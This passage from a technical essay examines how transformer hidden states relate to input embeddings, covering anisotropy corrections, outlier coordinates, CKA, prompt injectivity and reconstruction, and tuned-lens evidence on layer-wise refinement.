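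cos(h, e) = |e| / √(|e|² + |u₁|² + |u₂|² + …)

If the measured cosine is higher than this, the updates either add to the embedding or partly cancel one another. If it is lower, the updates either remove some of the embedding or reinforce one another. The hidden state's projection on the embedding shows whether the embedding has grown or shrunk.

### When unrelated vectors look alike

Vectors can look alike even when they are unrelated if they all share a common direction, which is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy at each layer as the average cosine between the states of randomly chosen words. The models were GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that learns by filling in masked words), and ELMo (an older kind of language model). In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until the states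 of almost any two words had nearly the same direction in the last layer.

To correct for this, he subtracted the average from every other cosine measured at the same layer. Suppose that one word's states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, while two random words have an average cosine of 0.99 at that layer. The word's states are then less alike than those of unrelated words, although someone who saw only the 0.95 might conclude that context hardly matters.

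This correction doesn't work for similarity to the input, which compares vectors from two different layers. A direction that all the hidden states share raises their cosines with one another, but raises their cosines with the embeddings only if the embeddings share it too. If they don't, it makes the hidden states longer and lowers the similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, subtracting the average would turn a similarity to the input of 0.05 into roughly −0.9, which has no meaningful interpretation. The baseline suggested earlier, a different token's embedding, doesn't have this problem.

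The embeddings alone show how much this baseline can matter. Unconfirmed, informal calculations put the average cosine between two different tokens' embeddings at 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.960 in GPT-Neo 125M, an open model of similar size. If GPT-Neo's layers replaced every token's embedding with a random other token's, the similarity to the input would still average 0.96.

The cause in GPT-Neo seems to be one large vector that all its embeddings share. The mean of the embeddings has a length of about 11, while a typical embedding has a length of 11.4. By Pythagoras, the part that distinguishes one token from another has a length of only about 3. The table shows what would happen if the layers changed only one of these two parts.

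| What the layers do | Cosine with own embedding | Cosine with another token's embedding | Cosine with own embedding after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shared part, replace the token's own part | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Remove the shared part, keep the token's own part | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the plain cosine is very high although nothing specific to the token remains, which researchers can detect by comparing with other tokens. In the second case, everything specific to the token remains, but the plain cosine is low and the comparison with other tokens shows only a modest difference. To see that the token's own part is intact, researchers need to subtract the mean embedding from the embeddings and the mean hidden state from the hidden states.

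*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of eight language models with the models' own word associations. At each layer, it subtracts the mean over 5,000 nouns before taking cosines. It leaves out the input embeddings because they mostly reflect which word it is, not its context. That makes sense for its question, but measuring similarity to the input requires those embeddings, so here they need the same subtraction.

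Each layer also needs its own baseline. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the similarity between words in several Llama models jumps at the second layer and then falls, whereas Ethayarajh saw a general rise.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks each layer using the average cosine between random pairs of vectors and the length of the mean vector divided by the average length. If all the vectors have about the same length, the first value is roughly the square of the second. The GPT-Neo figures fit this, since (11 / 11.4)² = 0.93. If the two values don't fit this relationship, the lengths probably vary a lot, and a few long vectors may dominate the mean.

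Chance similarity can be larger than the formula for random vectors predicts, even when the average cosine is close to 0. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for cases in a Llama model where one layer's update partly cancels the previous layer's update. As a baseline, it compared updates from neighbouring layers at different tokens. Their cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. That standard deviation is about twice the 0.016 that the formula gives for 4,096 dimensions, because the updates lie mostly in some 500 to 800 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from chance, rather than the six the formula implies.

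*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that a shared direction may reflect how a model encodes syntax, and that concentrating representations in fewer directions may help a model generalise. If so, subtracting the mean could remove something the model has learned, so it is safer to report the cosines both with and without the correction.

### How much does a static vector explain?

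Ethayarajh also tried to measure how well one fixed vector per word could replace its hidden states. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of a matrix containing all the states of one word at one layer (they measure how much the states spread along different directions, largest first), his measure is

share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

After he subtracted the same share for randomly chosen words, the result averaged below 5% in every layer of all three models. Without the subtraction, the share was around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and still below 5% in BERT and ELMo. He concluded that a static vector would be a poor replacement for the hidden states.

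If this were right, very little of a hidden state would depend on the token alone. But the 30% doesn't fit the cosines he reports. Suppose a word's vectors all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.6 with one another. Their mean then has a squared length of at least 0.6, so the direction of the mean alone accounts for at least 60% of their total squared length. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, the states of random words had a cosine of about 0.6, and states of the same word were more alike.

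The most likely explanation is that the calculation first subtracted each word's mean vector, as software for principal components normally does. The figure would then describe how a word's states vary around their mean, not how large the mean is. A word could have almost the same state in every sentence and still score below 5% if the small differences pointed in many directions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the token itself contributes little.

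### Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, worked out how strongly averaging the vectors over a text favours whatever the tokens share. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens whose vectors share a direction,

average cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m) × (1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the squared length of the part that varies between tokens divided by the squared length of the shared part. In their simulation with random vectors, ρ was about 41. Two single vectors would then have a cosine of about 0.02, but the averages of two sets of 100 vectors would have a cosine of 0.71.

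The effect also appeared in four real models trained on code. The ratio between the lengths of two programs explained 52 to 75% of the variation in how similar other programming languages seemed to Python.

This is another reason for caution about the results of Pandey and colleagues. They also measured the angle between consecutive updates, and found averages of 0.71 to 0.83 radians on reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 on small changes of wording. They interpret the difference as a sign that reasoning takes more complex computation. But if the reasoning prompts were longer, averaging over more tokens could have contributed to the difference.

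Updates in unrelated directions would be at a right angle (1.57 radians), so the averaged updates in these models point in rather similar directions. Yet *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found many consecutive updates in Llama with cosines of −0.15 to −0.25, or slightly more than a right angle. The two papers studied different models, but averaging could explain some of the disagreement, because consecutive updates at a single token may partly oppose each other while the component shared by all tokens keeps growing in one direction.

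### A few coordinates can decide the cosine

Sometimes the shared direction comes from just a few of a vector's numbers. The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| × |v|)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between random tokens. They ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose hidden states all have 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In two of XLNet's late layers, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% or more of the average cosine.

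In GPT-2's last layer, the same few coordinates also largely determined which tokens looked alike. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates that contributed most and checked how well cosines computed from the rest predicted the original ones. The new cosines explained 99.6% of the variance in the input layer but only 23% in the last layer.

Late hidden states have dominant coordinates, and the input embedding has none comparable. An outlier of this kind usually lowers the cosine between the two. Suppose that all 768 numbers in an embedding are 1 or −1, and that the hidden state is identical except for one number, which is 100 or −100 instead. Their cosine is 0.30 if that number kept its sign and 0.23 if it changed sign, although the other 767 numbers are the same.

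Outliers in real models can be even larger. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has an average of 180, while the others are close to 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.77. The other 767 coordinates together have a length of about 21. Even if they matched the embedding perfectly, the cosine would be only about 0.12, plus or minus a small contribution from the outlier itself.

These coordinates seem to matter much less to the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant ones to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet by zeroing the learned factor and constant that the normalisation applies to each, and the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The original values could still affect the spread by which the normalisation divides all the numbers, so the test may miss an indirect effect.

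The most effective remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. The test measured how well cosines between words agreed with people's ratings of their similarity. Without correction, the last layers agreed poorly, and earlier work had concluded that they become too specialised for the training task. After standardisation, they did as well as or better than the middle layers.

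Subtracting only the mean, as Schiekiera and colleagues do, helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers, the outlier coordinates vary so much from token to token that they still dominate the cosine after the subtraction.

When both the embeddings and the hidden states are standardised, their average cosine similarity is roughly the mean of one correlation per coordinate, computed across tokens between the coordinate's value in the embedding and its value in the hidden state. A coordinate that has become 100 times larger no longer counts for more than the others, but one that barely varies now counts just as much as the rest, so this measure isn't neutral either.

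### The first token can hide what the others do

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier coordinates often respond strongly to full stops and to the first token in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two different tokens had an average cosine above 0.99 if both were first in their texts, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

This probably also explains why the first token's hidden state hardly changes from layer 4 onward in Llama-2-13B and from layer 2 onward in Mistral-7B, once the token attracts most of the attention. *OrthoRank* links this stability to a few enormous values in fixed coordinates, which the residual connection carries forward. Later updates are too small to change the vector's direction much.

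A hidden state that barely changes from layer to layer can still be far from its token's embedding. For example, if a few coordinates become very large at layer 2 or 4, the state moves far from the embedding and stays there.

The other tokens' similarity to the first token drops sharply just after this layer, then tends to rise with depth as they all move towards the same nearly fixed direction. This shared movement could be one source of anisotropy in later layers.

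Averaging the vectors over a prompt can hide nearly all of this. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. A layer leaves the first vector unchanged and turns the other nine by 90 degrees. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the averages before and after the layer is 0.999, almost the same as if the layer had done nothing.

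If TinyLlama has a first token like Llama-2-13B's, the average similarities that Pandey and colleagues report for its middle layers should be close to 1. Their paper instead describes similarities of 0.70 to 0.85, and the same three phases in all three models. It doesn't give the lengths of the vectors, so the discrepancy is hard to resolve.

Excluding only the first token may not be enough. *OrthoRank* cites earlier findings that full stops and line breaks attract attention as the first token does in some models. These tokens also distort standardisation if they are in the sample used to compute the mean and standard deviation. If one value out of 512 is 1,000 and the rest are near 1, the standard deviation is about 44, and dividing by it makes the differences between ordinary tokens almost invisible. It is therefore better to remove such tokens before standardising and report their similarities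 separately.

### Can the network simply rotate its vectors?

A layer that applies the same rotation to every token's vector can reduce the vector's cosine similarity with the input embedding to 0 without losing any information, because reversing the rotation restores the vectors.

Residual connections make this expensive. To turn a hidden state h into its rotated version Rh, the layer has to add Rh − h. If the rotation turns h by an angle θ, the length of this update is

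2 × sin(θ/2) × |h|

Rotating a hidden state by 90 degrees takes an update 1.41 times as long as the state. Layers in most current models receive a normalised copy of the state, so they can't scale the update to the state's length. A layer can therefore apply the same rotation to all tokens only if their hidden states are about equally long.

But each update can be much shorter if the rotation happens gradually. Twelve layers that each turn the state by 7.5 degrees can together turn it by 90 degrees, and each update needs to be only 0.13 times as long as the state.

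In a model with tied embeddings, training may favor moving information about the current token into directions other than that of its input embedding. Later layers could still use the information there, and it wouldn't raise the score for predicting the same token again.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of residual connections on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained two nine-layer networks without attention, one with residual connections and one without. They compared each layer with the last layer using cosine similarity and CKA, which ignores rotations, and also applied the final classifier to the earlier layers. With residual connections, all three measures followed a similar trend. Without them, CKA no longer matched the other two, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to rotations.

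The experiment supports the idea that residual connections discourage rotations, but it doesn't show that transformers have none. The final classifier is fitted to the last layer's coordinates, so its accuracy on earlier layers, like the cosine, depends on whether those layers use the same coordinates. CKA and the cosine can also follow similar trends despite a rotation. If CKA rises from 0.6 to 1 over the layers while the cosine rises from 0.1 to 1, the early states may still be in a different coordinate system.

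### What CKA does and doesn't fix

To calculate CKA, put the vectors from one layer in a matrix X and those from the other in a matrix Y, with one row for each token, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as making a table of dot products between every pair of tokens at each layer and taking the cosine between the two tables. A rotation leaves all the dot products unchanged, and rescaling every vector by the same factor cancels out.

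As Jiang and colleagues explain, CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Multiplying a single coordinate by ten normally changes the result, so CKA doesn't solve the problem of outlier coordinates. Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA as the default measure, but they incorrectly write that it ignores every invertible linear transformation.

Long vectors affect CKA even more than they affect a plain average, because the entries in the tables it compares grow with the square of the vectors' length. A token whose vector is 100 times as long as the others has an entry 10,000 times as large as theirs. If a token's vector is this long at both layers, CKA can be close to 1 however the other vectors change. Jiang and colleagues also mention earlier work that found CKA sensitive to outliers.

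CKA can be high by chance too. For two unrelated sets of N random vectors in d dimensions, its value is about

d / (d + N)

Comparing fewer tokens raises the similarity, even between unrelated sets of random vectors. With 768 dimensions, the similarity between two such sets is 0.88 for 100 tokens and 0.07 for 10,000. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so two small sets have similar tables of pairwise similarities.

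This undermines one of Mitra and Kumar's results. They report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English sentences and their French or German translations in Mistral-7B, and take it as proof that the representations converge. But they compared only tokens that appear in both sentences, and required just three. Two unrelated sets of three random vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, have a CKA of 0.9993.

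CKA also produces one number for a whole set of tokens, so it can't show which tokens moved. To test for a rotation directly, researchers can find the single rotation that best maps the embeddings onto the hidden states, apply it, and measure the cosine again. They need many more tokens than dimensions to fit the rotation, and they should test it on vocabulary items not used for the fit. Otherwise the rotation could match the vectors by chance.

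### The controls a sound measurement needs

The basic measurement should take the cosine separately for each token, on ordinary text, with the last state captured before the final normalisation. It also needs the projection on the embedding, because the cosine can fall just from growth in length. The other explanations each call for a control of their own:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Several untrained copies of the model | Whether the architecture and starting weights produce the same curve |
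| The trained model's update lengths with random directions | Whether the lengths alone explain the fall |
| The embedding of a different token at the same position in another text | Whether the similarity is specific to the token |
| Centred and standardised coordinates, with means and spreads from separate text | Whether a shared direction or a few large coordinates decide the result |
| Separate curves for first tokens, full stops and line breaks | Whether unusual tokens drive the average |
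| A fitted rotation, tested on other vocabulary items | Whether the layers changed coordinates |

The different token used for comparison should ideally be about as common as the input token, since embeddings can also encode how often a word occurs. The untrained copies need the same corrections as the trained model, because untrained networks can also have shared directions. Random weights probably spread attention fairly evenly, so attention adds almost the same vector at neighbouring positions late in a text.

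A difference that remains after all these controls would be good evidence that training changed how much of the token's own direction the hidden states keep. Studies so far have mostly used only one or two of the controls. Pandey and colleagues ran untrained copies, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the mean at each layer, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* measured chance similarity on mismatched tokens. Running the full set on a model as small as GPT-2 should take little computing power.

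## Does low similarity mean that the input has been lost?

A hidden state can have almost no similarity to the input embedding and still identify the token perfectly. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the context adds (0, 10) to both. Each hidden state, (1, 10) or (−1, 10), has a cosine of about 0.10 with its own embedding, but the sign of the first number still identifies the token. The cosine also doesn't indicate whether the model uses this information, because it is the same whether a later layer reads the first number or only the second.

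### Finding BERT's input tokens in its hidden states

In an early study, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues tested whether tokens can be recovered from hidden states. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through the 12-layer version of BERT and tried to match each hidden state to the input vector at its position, choosing from all the input vectors in the same pair. There were 58 candidates on average, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

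Their simplest method picked the candidate nearest to the hidden state. This worked well up to layer 4, and then the success rate fell steadily with depth. They also trained a linear map for each layer to turn hidden states back into input vectors before the search. On sentences outside its training data, the map recovered 93% of the tokens at the last layer, and a small neural network did about as well. So the hidden states still contained most of the information that the plain search missed.

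Brunner and colleagues take the success of the plain search as a sign that hidden states stay close to their input embeddings up to layer 4, but the search can also succeed when the cosine is low, as with the token ranks in GPT-2. If the candidates pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.15 with the correct embedding would be higher than the cosines with 57 unrelated embeddings about 99.9% of the time.

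They also tested each map on layers it wasn't trained on. The map for layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12, while the map for layer 12 generally recovered more tokens the earlier the layer it was tested on. This may be because information about context gradually fills directions that are free in the early layers. The map for layer 1 could rely on those directions, but the map for layer 12 would have to use directions that carry the token's identity at every depth.

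The 93% measures recovery of both the word and its position, because the input vectors contain both. A map could pick the right candidate partly from its position in the text. On the other hand, the two sentences in each pair are often paraphrases, so many words occur twice and recovering the word alone isn't enough to pick the right occurrence. Searching the whole vocabulary, using only the tokens' own embeddings, would separate recovery of the word from recovery of its position.

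The result also can't simply carry over to next-token models, because their training, unlike BERT's, gives them little reason to restore the input token.

### How can a state mix many tokens and still identify one?

Brunner and colleagues also measured how sensitive each hidden state is to small changes in each input vector. If g(i) is the size of the gradient of the state with respect to input vector i, the share of the state's own token j is

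share = g(j) / (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n))

The median share of a state's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

They say that this strong mixing seems to contradict the high recovery rate. But with 58 tokens, a share of 10.7% means that the state is nearly seven times as sensitive to its own token as to an average other token. It doesn't mean that only 10.7% of the state comes from its own token, because the formula adds up the sizes of the other 57 effects as if they all pointed the same way. If those effects were equally large and at right angles to one another, their combined length would be only √57 ≈ 7.5 times that of a single effect, about the same as the effect of the state's own token. It is not very surprising that a map can find a component this large.

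### Why different prompts give different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the more general result that, with probability 1, no two different prompts give a next-token transformer the same final hidden state at the last token. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every part of the network must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Most current models meet this condition, but the original transformer doesn't, because its activation function (ReLU) sets negative numbers to zero, which creates a sharp corner.

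Suppose a model has a single weight w, and one prompt gives the state w while another gives w². The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of being exactly 0 or 1. In a real model, the squared distance between two prompts' states is an analytic function of all the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

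One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts end in different tokens, the network can pass on the last embedding. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the exceptional weights for all pairs together still have no volume. Gradient steps can stretch and bend a region of weights, but under these assumptions they can't squeeze it into a set with no volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

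The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are. If w is 1.000001 in the one-weight model, the two states differ by about 0.000001. The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, so injectivity doesn't come from training and can't help us decide whether trained layers refine their input.

Injectivity doesn't imply that different prompts get different answers either. The blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible* describes how thousands of people posted ChatGPT answers online as supposed counterexamples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the model's output probabilities. If the extension is right, even two prompts that both lead to "yes" give slightly different probabilities.

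### Does this hold on a real computer?

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and found no collisions, where two different prompts produce the same hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Both are well above their threshold for a collision, 0.000001.

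In a further test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible token to the end of each, and compared the resulting states. They again report no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number matches ten times the number of pairs of tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which suggests that they compared only continuations of the same prompt. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give about 12.6 billion pairs. If so, every pair differed only in the last token, whose embedding enters at the position they measured. Pairs that differ only in an early token would be a harder test.

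The blog post calls these tests a sanity check because they cover few of the possible prompts and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), a follow-up, also says that finding no collisions supports injectivity without proving it. Von Strauss points out that the proof doesn't cover low-precision arithmetic or clipping, both common in training. In his tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions at normal precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but he found a few at 4 bits.

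Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same hidden state at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, not its states. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose states can still take many values, whereas rounding the states can make two nearby states identical. Von Strauss also found that distances between states grow with depth because the vectors get longer, so the larger distances in Llama's last layer don't mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

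In limited precision, injectivity can't hold for every long prompt. A hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 787 tokens than possible states. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. "Lossless" is therefore strictly true only of the idealised model, although nearly all possible prompts of that length are random strings that nobody would write.

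### Reconstructing the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state. It then keeps that token fixed and does the same for each later position in turn. SipIt can recover the tokens one at a time because each state in a next-token model depends only on the current and earlier tokens. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

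On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. Song and Zhong found cosines close to 0 after the first layer of the same model. The model therefore retains the information in its input despite the low similarity, at least for prompts like these.

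SipIt doesn't show that the information is easy to read, though. It uses a copy of the model and the earlier tokens to test thousands of candidates against the exact state. A later layer can't search this way. It has to pick out the token in one pass, with fixed weights, despite everything that other layers have added to the state. SipIt can identify a token from a difference in the sixth decimal place, which may be too small for the next layer to use. The linear map that Brunner and colleagues used is better evidence of readable information, because it is a single step that a layer could also perform.

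### How much can a trained decoder read from one state?

SipIt needs the states at every position. According to the theorem, the last token's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that state. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct web text from the last token's final state. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the decoders got right.

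| Length of text | BERT large | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (0.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.7 |
| 64 tokens | 11.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| 256 tokens | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 512 tokens | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The scores for 512 tokens are close to what a decoder can get without reading much from the state. In a separate experiment with smaller models, Badger got 4.7% from an untrained transformer and 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token. He argues that this is expected because predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training doesn't reward a model for storing all of them in one vector.

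These numbers are consistent with the theorem, since each input can have a unique state even if a decoder can't learn to recover the input from it. Badger notes that practically every language model gives each input in any finite dataset a different output, and proposes calling a model invertible only if the inverse can be found with a reasonable amount of computing. His limit was about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so a larger decoder or longer training might recover more.

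He also checked the method on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. One reproduced 92% of its input with its original decoder, but a newly trained decoder recovered only 77%. The method can therefore miss information that is present, although an error of this size wouldn't explain scores near 5%.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A trained network reconstructed no prompts exactly from a single last-token state with added noise, but it reconstructed 94% of them from GPT-2's noise-free states at all positions. The noise accounts for part of this gap.

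Badger's scores are averages over a whole text, so they provide little evidence about whether the current token can be recovered. A decoder that always recovered the last token of a 512-token text, but no others, would score only 1 in 512. To study similarity to the input, researchers need to know how often a decoder recovers the token at the state's own position, at every layer of a next-token model.

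### Do later layers use the information?

Even if a linear map recovered the input perfectly from the hidden states, that wouldn't prove that the model uses the same information. The researchers built the map, and the model's own layers may use quite different directions in the hidden states.

Changing the hidden state would test more directly whether later layers use the information about the token. Researchers could replace the part of the state that the map uses to identify the token with the corresponding part for another token, then run the remaining layers. If the predictions change as they would if the other token had been in the text, the later layers use that part. Researchers should also check the predictions at later positions, because attention may pass the information on. In the "plasma" example from GPT-2, the model seemed to preserve a rare word and later copied it, which suggests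 that this sometimes happens. If no predictions change, the layers may still be using a second copy of the information in other directions.

### High similarity can hide what decides the output

Since a small update can change the predicted token, high similarity to the input embedding can be misleading too. Suppose the embedding is (10, 0), and the context adds (0, 1) in one sentence and (0, −1) in another. Both hidden states have a cosine of 0.995 with the embedding. Now let the unembedding rows be (0, 4) for "yes" and (0, −4) for "no":

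| Hidden state | Cosine with the embedding | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 0.995 | 4 | −4 |
| (10, −1) | 0.995 | −4 | 4 |

After the softmax, the first state makes "yes" about 3,000 times as likely as "no", and the second state does the opposite. (A final normalisation would shrink the scores, but longer unembedding rows could make up for it.) The embedding contributes nothing to any of the scores, so changing it to (−10, 0) would leave the predictions the same if the updates stayed the same.

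The projection onto the embedding is 1 for both states, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Subtracting the embedding does, because it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

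## Do the layers move the hidden state towards the final prediction?

The falling-loss claim is that each layer moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss. Similarity to the input can't test this, but we can test it directly by comparing each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

### Why training favours updates that lower the loss

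Jastrzębski and colleagues start from the loss L(h) that a network would have if it applied its final classifier directly to the hidden state h. If a layer adds a short update u, then approximately

L(h + u) ≈ L(h) + u · g

where g is the gradient of L at h. The loss falls if the dot product is negative, which means that the update points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient. Applying this at every layer gives

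L(final state) ≈ L(e) + u₁ · g₀ + u₂ · g₁ + … + uₙ · gₙ₋₁

where e is the input embedding, g₀ is the gradient at e, and g₁ is the gradient after the first layer. Training lowers the left side, so it tends to push the dot products down. But it only has to make their sum low. One layer can raise the loss if later layers lower it by more.

The approximation is also inaccurate for long updates. Suppose the state is a single number h, which starts at 1, and the loss is h². The gradient is 2, and an update of −3 points in the opposite direction, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 6. But the new state is −2, and the loss rises from 1 to 4. A negative cosine between the update and the gradient is therefore good evidence of a falling loss only if the update is short.

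### What the blocks of an image network do

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured this cosine in four ResNets, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average was negative in every block, and more negative in the later ones. In the last block of the 110-layer network it was about −0.1.

Two of the networks had early blocks with very long updates, so the approximation is not very informative about those blocks. Removing the first few of them ruined the networks' accuracy. The other two networks have extra layers between stages that change the size of the vectors, and removing any single block from these networks did far less damage. Jastrzębski and colleagues think the extra layers build new representations and most of the blocks refine them, which fits the stages Greff and colleagues proposed.

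Even the late blocks don't always lower the loss. On training images, the loss fell after each of the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, but on test images it rose after the last one. These blocks corrected many borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer, but the loss rose on images the network already classified correctly. A small update in any direction can only flip images near the boundary, so this doesn't show that the blocks target difficult cases, although random updates wouldn't correct more images than they spoil.

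### A small but consistent effect in Pythia

Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, but its absolute value never exceeded 0.05.

They compared this with 250 random vectors. Only 5% of the cosines between those vectors were below −0.0006, while nearly all the measured values were. The threshold is so close to zero because each vector covers a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token, which makes 8,388,608 dimensions. Cosines between random vectors with that many dimensions should have a standard deviation of 0.00035.

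So "95% of the time" seems to refer to sequences, and the layer could still move many individual tokens the wrong way. Suppose the cosines at single tokens average −0.005, with the standard deviation of 0.016 expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions, and all tokens have equally long updates and gradients. The layer would then raise the loss at about 37% of tokens, to a first approximation. But the cosine for the whole sequence would be about −0.005 with a standard deviation of only 0.0003, so it would practically always be negative. Separate cosines for each token would show how often the layer moves tokens the wrong way.

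Random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat. If the final classifier makes the same mistake on every text when it reads an early state, a layer could get a negative cosine everywhere by adding one constant vector that corrects it. Belrose and colleagues found such a mistake in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. At most layers, the lens's average token probabilities differ from the model's final ones by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Comparing each update with the gradient from a different text would show how much of the effect is specific to the text.

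The effect is also small relative to the whole update. A cosine of −0.05 means that only 0.05² = 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. To a first approximation, the other 99.75% has no immediate effect on the loss, though it could still be useful by preparing information for later layers or other positions. Lowering the loss right away is therefore only a small part of what the layers do.

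Belrose and colleagues also replaced each layer of the model in turn with the identity, which passes the hidden state on unchanged. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other layer barely increased perplexity. This is what one would expect if each later layer takes one small step that reduces the loss. But it would also happen if the other layers could make up for the missing one, and removing many layers at once does far more harm, as described earlier. The first layer again seems to do something other than refinement.

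### Wouldn't any deep network predict better at later layers?

Predictions that improve with depth are weak evidence of refinement. An image network without residual connections might detect edges first, then curves, then eyes, then faces. If a separate classifier were trained on each layer, those on later layers would do better, because faces are more informative about an image's class than edges are. But the early layers would contain no estimate of the class for later layers to improve.

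This objection applies to the main result of the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues built because the logit lens fails on several models. For each layer, the tuned lens has its own matrix A and vector b, and it applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to

A × h + b

Belrose and colleagues train A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, leaving the model unchanged. They start with A as the identity and take 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for computing anything that the model doesn't. The lens's predictions get better from layer to layer, but because each layer has its own map, the same would be true of the network that detects edges and faces.

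To answer the objection, we need a single readout that works at several layers. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 12B by applying each layer's map to the states of other layers. The loss rose only modestly when the layers were close together and more when they were far apart. Neighbouring layers therefore represent the prediction in nearly the same way, although the representation gradually changes with depth.

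They also checked whether the lens relies on information that the model uses. In the 18th layer of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output, replaced the hidden state's component along each direction with its average value, and ran the rest of the model. Directions that affected the lens's output more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

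In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often gives the input token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers, which suggests that the states still resemble the input. The tuned lens gets much better next-token predictions from BLOOM's states than the logit lens does, so a state can resemble its input token and also contain a prediction of the next one.

### One readout for all 48 layers of GPT-2

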